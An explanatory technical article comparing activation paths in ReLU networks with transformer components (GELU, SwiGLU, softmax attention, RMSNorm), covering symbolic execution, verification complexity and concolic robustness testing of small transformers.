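# Do activation paths carry over from ReLU networks to transformers? GELU, softmax and attention

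## What a path is in a ReLU network, and what a transformer block computes

An activation path is a record of which neurons in a neural network are on and which are off for a given input. In a network built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, the inputs that share a path form a region with flat sides. On that region the network is exactly an affine function, meaning that it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant vector. Software engineers have long analysed programs path by path, and researchers have adapted their methods to prove properties of ReLU networks, such as that no small change to an image alters its label. Large language models are transformers, which contain smooth functions and products of input-dependent quantities, so it is not obvious that they have paths in this sense.

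A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together turn an input vector x into f(Ax + b). Each row of A and the matching entry of b belong to one neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, adds the bias and applies f. Training sets the weights, and they stay constant afterwards.

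Without activation functions, a stack of layers could compute only what a single affine layer can. If one layer computes W₁x + b₁ and the next applies W₂ and b₂, the two together compute W₂W₁x + W₂b₁ + b₂, which is also an affine function. The activation function f makes the network nonlinear. The simplest common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged.

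### Symbolic execution of a program

Symbolic execution is a technique from program analysis that runs a program on symbols in place of numbers. Take four lines that price a parcel of weight w:

```
fee = 2*w + 3
if w > 10: fee = fee - 4
if fee < 9: fee = 9
return fee
```

An ordinary test runs the program at w = 5 and gets 13, which doesn't show what the program returns at w = 6. Symbolic execution leaves w unknown, so after the first line fee is the expression 2w + 3. At the second line the analysis follows both branches, recording the constraint w > 10 for one and w ≤ 10 for the other. Each branch splits again at the third line. The constraints collected along a path form its path condition. Whenever the program tests a condition c, the analysis adds c to the path condition on one branch and "not c" on the other.

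Each constraint can be written as a condition on the input, the weight w. After the discount, the fee is 2w − 1, so on that branch the test fee < 9 means w < 5. One of the four paths therefore requires both w > 10 and w < 5, which is impossible, so a constraint solver discards it as infeasible. On the three remaining paths, the fee is 9 for w < 3, 2w + 3 for w from 3 to 10, and 2w − 1 for w above 10. These cases describe the program completely and show that the fee never drops below 9.

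### From neurons to branches

A network as usually written has no branches for symbolic execution to follow, so *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) rewrites it as code that has them. The paper's tool, DeepCheck, turns each neuron into a short loop that adds up the weighted inputs and the bias, followed by an if-statement that sets the neuron's value to the sum if it is positive and to zero otherwise. The program computes the same function as the network. Its loops run a fixed number of times whatever the input, so it has exactly one branch point per ReLU.

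One run of the program takes one branch at every neuron, so the list of branches taken records which neurons are on and which are off. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines this list as a function that assigns true or false to every hidden neuron, and calls it the activation pattern. The paper draws the same comparison with the execution paths of software. When a neuron's sum is exactly zero, DeepCheck's code treats the neuron as off, while Sun and colleagues count it as on. This difference doesn't affect the output, because both branches return zero there.

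DeepCheck follows the path of a particular image and searches for misclassified inputs on that path, rather than trying to list all paths. The test network classified 784-pixel images of handwritten digits with 92% accuracy and had layers of ten neurons each. Gopinath and colleagues treated one pixel, X, as unknown and fixed the other 783. Along the path, every neuron's sum then has the form B + C·X with known numbers B and C, and the path condition is a conjunction of inequalities that specify whether each sum is positive. They added the requirement that some wrong label score highest and gave all the constraints to Z3, an off-the-shelf constraint solver. For each of ten training images, one per digit, the solver found at least one pixel whose change made the network misclassify the image. The images of 2, 3 and 6 each had one such pixel, and the image of 7 had 47.

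The search covered only changes that keep the image on its original path. Even if it found nothing, the image may still be vulnerable to a change that moves it to another path, so a proof that it isn't vulnerable has to cover every path.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is a network with one input, two neurons, and an output that subtracts the second neuron's value from the first's. Each neuron's ReLU acts as an if-statement, and two if-statements give four activation patterns.

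| First neuron | Second neuron | Path condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1, so x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x > 0 and x ≤ 1 | x |
| on | on | x > 0 and x > 1, so x > 1 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| off | on | x ≤ 0 and x > 1 | infeasible |

Suppose someone wants a proof that f never exceeds 1. No number of test inputs can supply it, since the real line has infinitely many points, but three linear checks can. For each feasible path, add "the output is greater than 1" to the path condition and look for a solution:

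- x ≤ 0 and 0 > 1 has no solution.
- 0 < x ≤ 1 and x > 1 has no solution.
- x > 1 and 1 > 1 has no solution.

Every real number satisfies one of the three path conditions, so no input takes f above 1. Had the claim been that f never exceeds 0.9, the second check would have had solutions, x = 0.95 among them, and each would have been a concrete counterexample. (With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, in both neurons, the table has no counterpart.)

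Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, give rules that do this for any ReLU network. Their procedure keeps track of the part of the network still to run, an affine function α from the original input to the current intermediate values, and the path condition. At an affine layer, it composes the layer with α, which gives another affine function. At the ReLU of neuron i, it branches. One branch adds the inequality α(x)ᵢ ≥ 0 to the path condition and leaves α unchanged. The other adds the opposite inequality and sets entry i of α to zero. When no layers remain, the path condition is a list of linear inequalities in the original input, and α gives the network's output for every input that satisfies them. Schlüter and colleagues prove that the path conditions divide the input space into polyhedra (sets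 with flat faces) without gaps or overlaps, and that the affine functions on these polyhedra together reproduce the network exactly.

In their running example, |x − y| = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), zero counts as on by convention, so both neurons are on when x = y. That pattern is feasible, but only along a line, which has no area. The network therefore has three feasible patterns but only two linear regions, which are connected sets of inputs on which the network equals one affine function. So a cell, the set of inputs that share one feasible pattern, can be smaller than the linear region that contains it.

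The word "path" thus covers five properties of a ReLU network. They are worth considering separately because another kind of network may have only some of them.

1. There are finitely many cells: n ReLUs have at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns.
2. Each cell is a polyhedron, because its path condition is a conjunction of linear inequalities.
3. On each cell the network equals one affine function.
4. The cells cover the input space exactly. Every input lies in one and only one cell, and the affine function there gives the network's true output rather than an estimate of it.
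5. A cheap test decides whether a given pattern is feasible. The test is linear programming, the standard method for finding a point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities, and it runs in polynomial time.

The proof that f stays at or below 1 used all five. It terminated because there were finitely many cells, and each check was linear because the cells were polyhedral and the outputs affine. The feasibility test removed the fourth row of the table, and the remaining three checks were enough because the cells covered every input.

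### Verification queries and what they cost

*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) considers only properties that can be expressed as linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. A verification query consists of the network and these constraints. The question is whether any input that meets the input constraints produces an output that meets the output constraints. The output constraints usually describe a failure, so an answer of "no" proves the property and "yes" comes with a counterexample. For the two-neuron network, the query has no input constraint, and its output constraint is f(x) > 1. For an image classifier, the input constraints might let each pixel of a given photograph vary slightly, and the output constraint might be that "dog" scores at least as high as "cat". Each label other than "cat" needs a separate query.

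A verifier is sound if it never gives a wrong answer, and complete if it always ends with a definite answer. A program that replies "unknown" to every query is sound but not complete. Checking every path of a ReLU network in exact arithmetic is both, but it is too slow for all but very small networks. The ACAS Xu networks, a family of 45 built to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many will be infeasible, but identifying those also takes computation.

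Deciding whether a ReLU network has a failing input is NP-complete, so the difficulty isn't just a defect of naive enumeration. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. The easier half of the proof shows that solutions to this problem can be checked that quickly. The proposed solution is an activation pattern, which fixes every ReLU and so makes the network affine on the corresponding cell. Linear programming then decides whether the cell contains a failing input. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves this half for arbitrary piecewise linear activation functions, including a polynomial bound that an earlier argument had left out.

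The other half shows that ReLU networks can encode 3SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃". In the construction Bollig presents, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) then equals 0 when all three variables are false and 1 otherwise, which is the truth value of the clause. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The network adds up the values of its k clauses, and the sum equals k exactly when all of them are true.

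The inputs are real numbers, so they could still take values such as 0.4. A second gadget, ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, rules this out because it is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Deciding whether some input makes every such gadget zero and the clause sum equal to k is then equivalent to the original puzzle, so a fast verifier would solve 3SAT fast. According to *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the problem stays NP-hard even with a single layer and simple specifications.

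So the fifth property makes each path quick to test but doesn't reduce the number of paths. Practical verifiers can avoid checking most of them. The solver in *Reluplex* (2017), which *DeepSafe* (2017) describes as both sound and complete, first solves the linear part of the problem without the ReLU constraints. It derives bounds on each neuron's sum from the linear equations, and these bounds often determine whether the neuron is on or off. The solver splits only when they don't, trying "on" and "off" in turn.

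In the two-neuron network, suppose a query restricts x to the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. Then x − 1 lies between −0.8 and −0.2, so the first neuron is always on, the second is always off, f(x) is x, and no split is necessary. The Reluplex work used such methods to prove several properties of ACAS Xu networks, although its worst case is still exponential as far as anyone knows.

### The transformer block

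A transformer takes a sequence of vectors x₁, …, xₙ. In a language model, each vector stands for a token (a word or fragment of a word) and its position in the text. The sequence passes through a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

Before each part, many current language models rescale the vectors with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For a vector x with d entries,

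RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε),

where xᵢ here is the i-th entry, gᵢ is a trained constant and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Attention starts from three trained matrices Q, K and V. At each position i they produce a query qᵢ = Qxᵢ, a key kᵢ = Kxᵢ and a value vᵢ = Vxᵢ. Position i then compares its query with the key of each position j through a scaled dot product,

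sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d_k,

where d_k is the length of the key vectors. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add to one,

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ),

and the output at position i is the weighted average Σⱼ pᵢⱼvⱼ. In models that generate text, j and m run only up to i, so that no position draws on later tokens. A block runs several such attention heads side by side, joins their outputs into one long vector and multiplies it by another trained matrix.

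A case with single numbers in place of vectors shows what this does. Let Q, K and V all equal 1, and let the tokens be x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. At the second position the query is 2, so the scores are 2 · 1 = 2 and 2 · 2 = 4. Softmax gives weights of about 0.12 and 0.88, and the output is 0.12 · 1 + 0.88 · 2, or 1.88. If x₁ rises to 2, the output is 2; if it rises to 3, the output is 2.88. Two equal steps in the input have moved the output by 0.12 and then by 0.88. Written out, the output is

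(x₁ exp(x₁x₂) + x₂ exp(x₂²)) / (exp(x₁x₂) + exp(x₂²)).

Attention multiplies input-dependent quantities together, both inside the softmax exponentials (queries with keys) and outside them (attention weights with values), whereas every multiplication in a ReLU network is by a constant weight.

The feed-forward part is closer to the networks above. Bollig describes its typical form as two layers, with ReLU after the first and no activation function after the second. Many language models replace ReLU with a smooth function. One is GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Another is SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)), also known as Swish, which uses the logistic sigmoid in place of Φ. Both approach ReLU far from zero and are slightly negative for negative inputs.

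| z | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU(z) | −0.004 | −0.159 | 0 | 0.841 | 2.996 |
| SiLU(z) | −0.142 | −0.269 | 0 | 0.731 | 2.858 |

A further variant, SwiGLU, applies SiLU to one linear map of the input and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by a second linear map of the same input:

SwiGLU(x) = SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x),

where ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. A third matrix W₃ brings the result back to the original length. This is again a product of two quantities that both depend on the input.

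Each part of the block adds its output to what came in, an arrangement known as a residual connection. With h for the intermediate result, the whole block is

h = x + Attention(RMSNorm(x)),

output = h + W₃ · SwiGLU(RMSNorm(h)).

Bollig's version normalises after each addition instead, as the original transformer did. After the last block, a linear map produces one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

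An analysis that only needs the most likely token can leave out that final softmax, because softmax never changes which score is highest. Gopinath and colleagues likewise stopped their program just before the softmax of their digit classifier. The softmax inside attention can't be left out this way, because its weights multiply the value vectors and everything later in the network depends on the resulting numbers.

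## Which properties of paths GELU, softmax and attention lose

Replace ReLU with GELU in the two-neuron network and keep the weights the same. The network then computes

g(x) = GELU(x) − GELU(x − 1) = x·Φ(x) − (x − 1)·Φ(x − 1).

| x | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU version, f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU version, g(x) | −0.113 | 0.159 | 0.5 | 0.841 | 1.113 | 1.041 |

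Three linear checks proved that f never exceeds 1. But g exceeds 1 for every x above about 1.33, and it peaks at about 1.113 near x = 2.

The function g has no linear regions either. Φ is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series, so g is analytic too. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval, however short, agree everywhere. If g were affine on some interval, it would therefore be affine on the whole line. But g tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right, and no affine function does that. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which introduced GELU, describes it as curved at all points. Strictly, GELU's second derivative is zero at √2 and −√2, but it is not zero throughout any interval.

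### One path and a harder formula

Written as code, the two kinds of neuron look like this:

```
ReLU:   if z > 0: y = z
        else:     y = 0

GELU:   y = z * Phi(z)
```

The GELU neuron has no branch, so a program for a GELU network has exactly one path, however many neurons there are, and every input satisfies its empty path condition. This removes the exponential number of paths, but the remaining path no longer ends in a simple formula. Symbolic execution of the two-neuron network now returns the formula for g, but we still have to decide whether any x makes g greater than 1, and linear programming doesn't apply. Belano, Tortorella and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI* that Φ can't be written in terms of elementary functions. In a deep network, each layer also nests another Φ around the ones before it.

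Adding a branch to GELU doesn't help. The code could test whether z > 0 and compute z·Φ(z) in both cases, but this would double the number of paths without simplifying the formula. Splitting ReLU at zero is useful because the function is simpler on each side.

A version of this problem came up early in software testing, where testers often measure how thorough a set of tests is by the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. A program without branches scores 100% on the first input. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) argues that a network's control flow doesn't capture what the network has learned, so it tracks the state of each neuron instead, counting a neuron as on if the activation function leaves its sum unchanged. GELU leaves a sum unchanged only when it is exactly zero, so practically every GELU neuron would be off under this definition.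 The sign of the sum is an obvious substitute, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage, a related measure, as designed for ReLU but easy to adapt. Testing only requires a label for each neuron, but a path-by-path proof also requires the labels to determine which affine function the network computes.

Real implementations of GELU contain a few branches. According to Belano and colleagues, the exact version in PyTorch computes Φ from a piecewise polynomial of degree seven. The pieces are part of the numerical routine and don't depend on the trained weights.

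### Testing the components

**GELU and SiLU.** The signs of the n neurons' sums still divide a GELU network's inputs into at most 2ⁿ cells. In the first layer the cells are polyhedra, because each sum is an affine function of the input. In later layers their boundaries can curve. For example, suppose a second-layer neuron has the sum GELU(x) + GELU(y) − 1. With ReLU, the sum would be zero along three connected straight pieces. With GELU, it is zero along a curve through (1.14, 0), (0.67, 0.67) and (0, 1.14), which don't lie on one line. Because of these curved boundaries, linear programming can no longer decide whether a sign pattern is feasible.

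GELU and SiLU are still the mildest case, because each depends on a single number and stays near ReLU. GELU differs from ReLU by at most about 0.170, at sums near ±0.75, and SiLU by at most about 0.278, at sums near ±1.28.

**Squared ReLU**, max(0, z)², has the same on/off switch as ReLU, so it shows what the switch does without affine pieces. In the two-neuron network it gives the same three cells as before, with outputs 0, x² and 2x − 1, so the middle piece is no longer affine. Each further layer can double the degree, so after ten layers the formula for one path may be a polynomial of degree 1,024. Cell walls can also curve. For example, ReLU(x)² + ReLU(y)² = 1 is a quarter circle where x and y are both positive.

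**SwiGLU** is the most widely used gated variant in recent language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). The Qwen3 dense models use it, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), while Gemma uses GeGLU, the same layer with GELU in place of SiLU.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, also defines a version with a ReLU gate, ReGLU(x) = max(0, W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x). Where a ReGLU neuron is on, its value is the product of two linear functions of x, which is quadratic. If W₁ and W₂ are equal, ReGLU is squared ReLU. A piecewise linear gate with more pieces still leaves a product, because on each piece the layer multiplies p·a + q by b, where p and q are constants and a and b are matching entries of W₁x and W₂x. SwiGLU and ReGLU can differ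 by 0.278·|b|, which has no upper limit because b can be arbitrarily large.

Shazeer's experiments suggest that removing this product hurts performance more than removing smoothness. He trained versions of T5, a transformer language model, with different feed-forward layers but the same number of parameters and amount of computation. The table gives each version's log-perplexity on held-out text, which measures prediction error, so lower is better.

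| Feed-forward layer | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.679 |
| Bilinear (two linear maps multiplied, no activation function) | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU brought no improvement here, while multiplying two linear maps brought most of the improvement even without an activation function. Each layer type had one full-length run, and repeated shorter runs varied by up to about 0.01, so the order among the last three is uncertain. This evidence suggests that a designer who wanted ReLU paths back could drop GELU with little loss in performance, but dropping the product would make the model worse. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that the reason the product helps is still poorly understood.

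**Attention.** In the earlier single-number example, the score between the two tokens is x₁x₂, which is linear in either token when the other is fixed, but not when both vary. The score is 0 at (0, 0) and 4 at (2, 2), so an affine function would give 2 at the midpoint (1, 1), but the score there is 1. After the first block, a change to one token can alter the vectors at many positions, so in general both the queries and the keys vary.

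Softmax then makes every weight depend on every score. In the same example, scores of 2 and 4 gave weights of 0.12 and 0.88. Adding a third token with a score of 4 changes the weights to about 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, although the first two scores stay the same. An analyst can study GELU one neuron at a time, but softmax has as many inputs as there are scores. Softmax also has no affine pieces, for much the same reason as g. It is analytic, so if it were affine on a small region, it would be affine everywhere. Because its weights stay between 0 and 1, it would then have to be constant, and it isn't.

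Even without softmax, attention multiplies queries, keys and values together. *Attention is a Smoothed Cubic Spline* (Lai, Lim and Liu, 2024) shows that attention with ReLU in place of softmax is therefore piecewise cubic.

**RMSNorm.** With all gᵢ equal to 1 and ε negligible, RMSNorm maps both (3, 4) and (6, 8) to about (0.85, 1.13). The output depends on the vector's direction and hardly at all on its length, so RMSNorm is not affine on any region. It affects signs less. RMSNorm divides by a positive number, and the SwiGLU layer after it has no bias in the block given earlier, so each gate's sum is still positive on exactly one side of a flat boundary in h.

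The table below compares these components on the five properties. A cell is a set of inputs with the same gate signs, and a component without gates has a single cell, its whole input space. "Cover only" means that every input lies in exactly one cell, but no affine function gives the true output on that cell.

| Component | Finitely many cells | Polyhedral cells | Affine on each cell | Exact cover | Cheap feasibility test |
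|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU layers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| GELU or SiLU layers | yes | first layer only | no | cover only | first layer only |
| Squared ReLU layers | yes | first layer only | no, polynomial | cover only | first layer only |
| ReGLU layers | yes | first layer only | no, polynomial | cover only | first layer only |
| SwiGLU layers | yes | first layer only | no | cover only | first layer only |
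| Query–key product | one cell | trivially | no, bilinear | cover only | trivially |
| Softmax | one cell | trivially | no | cover only | trivially |
| Weights times values | one cell | trivially | no, bilinear | cover only | trivially |
| RMSNorm | one cell | trivially | no | cover only | trivially |

Every component except ReLU loses the affine pieces, and stacking the components can't restore them in general. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients whose denominators are never zero, such as those in softmax and RMSNorm. In exact arithmetic, a transformer made of SwiGLU, softmax attention and RMSNorm is therefore analytic from its input vectors to its output scores. Either it has no linear regions or it is a single affine function everywhere. (Model theory supplies a weaker kind of finiteness that such networks do keep.)

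Smoothness is an advantage for some purposes. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) replace activation functions with polynomials so that networks can run on encrypted data. They prove that the resulting error is asymptotically smaller for analytic functions such as GELU than for ReLU.

### "GELU is almost ReLU"

Since the curves are so close, it is tempting to carry on with ReLU paths and treat the difference as noise. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, make a move of this kind. They propose to explain what networks have learned through the polyhedral cells of ReLU networks, and remark that their arguments also apply to GELU. They do concede that with smooth functions the edges of the cells would be curved or blurred. Spelled out as a route to a proof, the reasoning has five steps:

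1. GELU(z) is within 0.170 of ReLU(z) for every z.
2. So a GELU layer gives nearly the same output as a ReLU layer with the same weights.
3. So the whole GELU network stays close to its ReLU copy.
4. So the copy's cells and affine functions describe the GELU network.
5. So whatever a path-by-path proof establishes for the copy holds for the GELU network.

Step 1 is true. Step 2 depends on the width of the layer. The ungated feed-forward layers in Shazeer's base model have 3,072 neurons. Suppose each neuron contributes to a given output with a weight of size 0.02. If every neuron is off by 0.170 and the weights all have the same sign, the output is off by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.170, or about 10.4. GELU is never above ReLU, so the neurons' errors all have the same sign and can cancel only if the weights differ in sign. Even with half the weights positive and half negative, the worst-case error is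 about 5.

Typical errors are much smaller. For a sum with a standard normal distribution, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives a root-mean-square gap of about 0.127. With weights of random sign, the output would then be off by about 0.14. That may be accurate enough to describe typical behaviour, but a proof has to hold for every allowed input, so it must either account for inputs that bring thousands of sums close to 0.75 at once or rule them out.

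In step 3 the errors pass through further layers, which can enlarge them. Attention is sensitive to errors because it exponentiates its scores. An error that raises one score by 1 multiplies the weight on that key by about 2.7 relative to the others.

Step 4 also requires the slopes to agree. ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, while GELU's rises from about −0.08 at z = −1 to one half at zero and 1.08 at z = 1. If the sums in a layer of 3,072 neurons have a standard normal distribution, about 2,100 lie between −1 and 1 for a typical input. Most neurons are then partway between off and on, and the copy's affine function can have quite different slopes from the GELU network's.

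The two-neuron network is a counterexample to step 5, because f never exceeds 1 but g does. The difference f(x) − g(x) is the gap at x minus the gap at x − 1, and both gaps lie between 0 and 0.170. Since f never exceeds 1, we can still conclude that g never exceeds 1.17. A result about the ReLU copy therefore carries over if it holds with a margin larger than a proven bound on the difference between the networks. For a wide layer with an error bound of 10, few useful properties will hold with such a large margin.

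### GELU as a soft gate

Another connection between GELU and on/off patterns is exact for one layer. Hendrycks and Gimpel derived GELU from a random gate that multiplies z by 1 with probability Φ(z) and by 0 otherwise, which gives an average output of z·Φ(z). At z = 1, the gate is open 84% of the time, so the average output is 0.84. ReLU works the same way, except that its gate is always open when z is positive and always closed when z is negative.

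Applied to the two-neuron network, this explains why g exceeds 1. At x = 2 the ReLU network follows a single path, on which both neurons are on. If the random gates are independent, all four patterns occur:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Probability at x = 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.004 | 0 |
| on | off | 0.155 | 2 |
| on | on | 0.822 | 1 |
| off | on | 0.019 | −1 |

The average is 0.310 + 0.822 − 0.019, or 1.113. Most of the excess comes from the pattern with only the first neuron on, which a ReLU network can't produce at x = 2. The pattern with only the second neuron on has a small effect, though the ReLU network can't produce it at any x. Discarding infeasible paths shortened the ReLU analysis, but no pattern can be discarded here. The average over patterns also doesn't extend to a deep network, because applying GELU to an average gives a different result from averaging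 GELU's outputs.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, derive SiLU in a similar way. They treat a ReLU neuron as a hard choice of the larger of two affine functions, z and 0. The soft version weights the two functions by the softmax of their values. The weight on z is exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1), the logistic sigmoid of z, so the weighted sum is SiLU. In their model, each neuron's input comes from one of two noisy clusters, and the weights are the probabilities of the two clusters given the input. As the noise shrinks to zero, the soft version becomes ReLU.

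A parameter β connects the two versions by multiplying z inside the sigmoid by β/(1 − β). At β = 0.5 the result is SiLU, and as β approaches 1 it becomes ReLU. At β = 0.9 the largest gap from ReLU is 0.031. GELU falls between SiLU and ReLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel approximate it by z times the sigmoid of 1.702z, which is accurate to about 0.02 and corresponds to β of roughly 0.63. *Curvature Tuning* (2025) uses β as a single control to adjust a trained ReLU network without retraining it.

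Under the soft reading, every neuron still has a state, now a number between 0 and 1. Balestriero and Baraniuk observe that a hard choice, as in a ReLU path, carries no information about how close the input was to the boundary, and the soft state adds this information. But the soft reading doesn't restore the finite list of cases, each with its own affine function, that a ReLU network has.

The signs of neurons' sums, even without their sizes, are informative about a GELU network. Black and colleagues recorded which neurons had positive sums in layers of GPT-2 Small, a language model that uses GELU, and grouped tokens whose on/off codes differed for only a few neurons. One early-layer group contained "http" and "https", and a later one contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. These selected examples, which the researchers interpreted by eye, suggest that on/off codes reflect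 meaning. That is useful for interpreting a model but doesn't bound its output.

Black and colleagues leave open how to extend their cells to attention, where positions interact by multiplication. Balestriero and Baraniuk's softening also relates softmax to a hard choice of the largest score. With a hard choice, attention would no longer multiply values by weights. But the scores would still be products of queries and keys, so the boundaries between choices would generally be curved.

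## The branches that remain in transformer code

In exact arithmetic, a transformer made of SwiGLU, softmax attention and RMSNorm has a single path. The code that runs it still contains if-statements that depend on the input. Some of these compute the same formula in both branches, as a sign test added to GELU would, so they add paths to the code without adding pieces to the function.

### The row maximum in softmax

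The softmax formula fails on a computer when scores are large. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(89) already exceeds the largest number that the format can hold. Programmers therefore find the largest score m and subtract it from every score:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ − m) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − m).

*DeepStability* (2022) explains that subtracting the largest score, m, from every score makes the largest input to the exponential zero, which guards against overflow, and puts a 1 in the denominator, which rules out division by zero. In exact arithmetic, the subtraction doesn't change the result, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(−m).

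A loop of comparisons finds m:

```
m = s[0]
for j = 1 to n-1:
    if s[j] > m: m = s[j]
```

The loop makes n − 1 comparisons for n scores, so it has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ paths. A path shows which scores set a new maximum, and the last of these belongs to the highest-scoring key. The output formula is the same on every path.

In the earlier single-number example, the loop at the second position compares x₂² with x₁x₂. The second key wins when x₂(x₂ − x₁) > 0. The lines x₂ = 0 and x₁ = x₂ therefore cut the plane into four wedges, and opposite wedges share a path. Unlike at a ReLU boundary, neither the output nor any of its derivatives changes abruptly there, so an analyst can drop the comparison from the mathematical description without losing anything. (If attention kept only the winning key, the comparisons would divide the function too, into regions that form a power diagram.)

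The two sides of a branch can do different arithmetic and still compute the same function. *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) describes a version of softmax that updates the maximum and the denominator in one pass. With scores of 2 and 4, the denominator starts at exp(0) = 1. The second score sets a new maximum, so the loop multiplies the denominator by exp(2 − 4) and adds exp(0), which gives 1.135. The weights are 0.135/1.135 and 1/1.135, or 0.12 and 0.88 as before. A short proof by induction shows that this method always gives the same result as ordinary softmax.

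### Concolic testing of transformers

Branches that don't affect the formula can still guide a search for errors. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to look for small changes to an image that alter the label a transformer gives it. Concolic testing, from "concrete" and "symbolic", runs a program on an actual input and keeps a symbolic record of the path. It then solves for an input that leaves this path at a chosen branch. Sun and colleagues brought the technique to neural networks because ReLU networks have too many activation patterns for symbolic execution to cover.

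The transformer tester builds on PyCT, a concolic tester for Python. PyCT stores each tracked value as a number and a formula, and every arithmetic operation updates both. Standard tensor libraries hide the individual operations, so Hong and colleagues rewrote attention in plain Python with lists, loops and if-statements. When the code compares two tracked values, PyCT queues a constraint that combines the path condition up to that point with the negation of the latest comparison. A constraint solver looks for an input that satisfies a queued constraint, PyCT runs the program on that input, and the cycle repeats.

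The solver's encoding doesn't support exponentials, so the tester replaces the argument of each one with its value in the current run. Attention weights therefore enter the formulas as constants, even though they vary with the input. Comparisons before the first softmax remain exact, but formulas after it are approximate. Hong and colleagues therefore count a label change only after running the original model on the new input.

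Their toy example has two tokens, 2 and 1, and treats the first as an unknown v. Apart from a common factor of 1/√2, the attention scores are:

| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 3v² + 6v + 3 | 6v + 6 |
| Second query | 6v + 6 | 12 |

At v = 2 the rows are 27 and 18, then 18 and 12, so the first key wins both. If the tester negates the comparison in the second row, the second key must win there, which requires 12 > 6v + 6, or v < 1. The path condition also preserves the outcome in the first row, which requires v ≤ −1 or v ≥ 1. Both requirements hold only when v ≤ −1. The solver returns v = −3, which changes the toy model's label from 9 to 8.

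The output doesn't jump where a different entry becomes the maximum, so the branch didn't cause the new label. But the second query's attention weight on the first key is about 99% at v = 2 and almost zero at v = −3. Negating a comparison leads the solver to inputs with quite different attention weights, where a new label is more likely.

The main experiment used the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Hong and colleagues tested three small transformers, with about 108,000 to 397,000 parameters, and two larger convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16. This gave 500 model-image pairs. For each pair, the tester could change one of the image's 3,072 input coordinates and had 900 seconds. The comparison method was differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate changes using only the model's outputs.

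| Model | Labels changed by differential evolution | Labels changed by concolic testing |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 4 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 8 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 9 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| ResNet18 | 21 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| VGG16 | 33 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

Concolic testing succeeded on 300 of the 500 pairs (60%), and differential evolution, the baseline, on 75 (15%). The convolutional networks raised these rates, which were 47% and 7% on the transformers alone. Differential evolution stopped improving near the end of the 900 seconds, perhaps because it had used up its allowed model queries, so a better-tuned baseline might narrow the gap.

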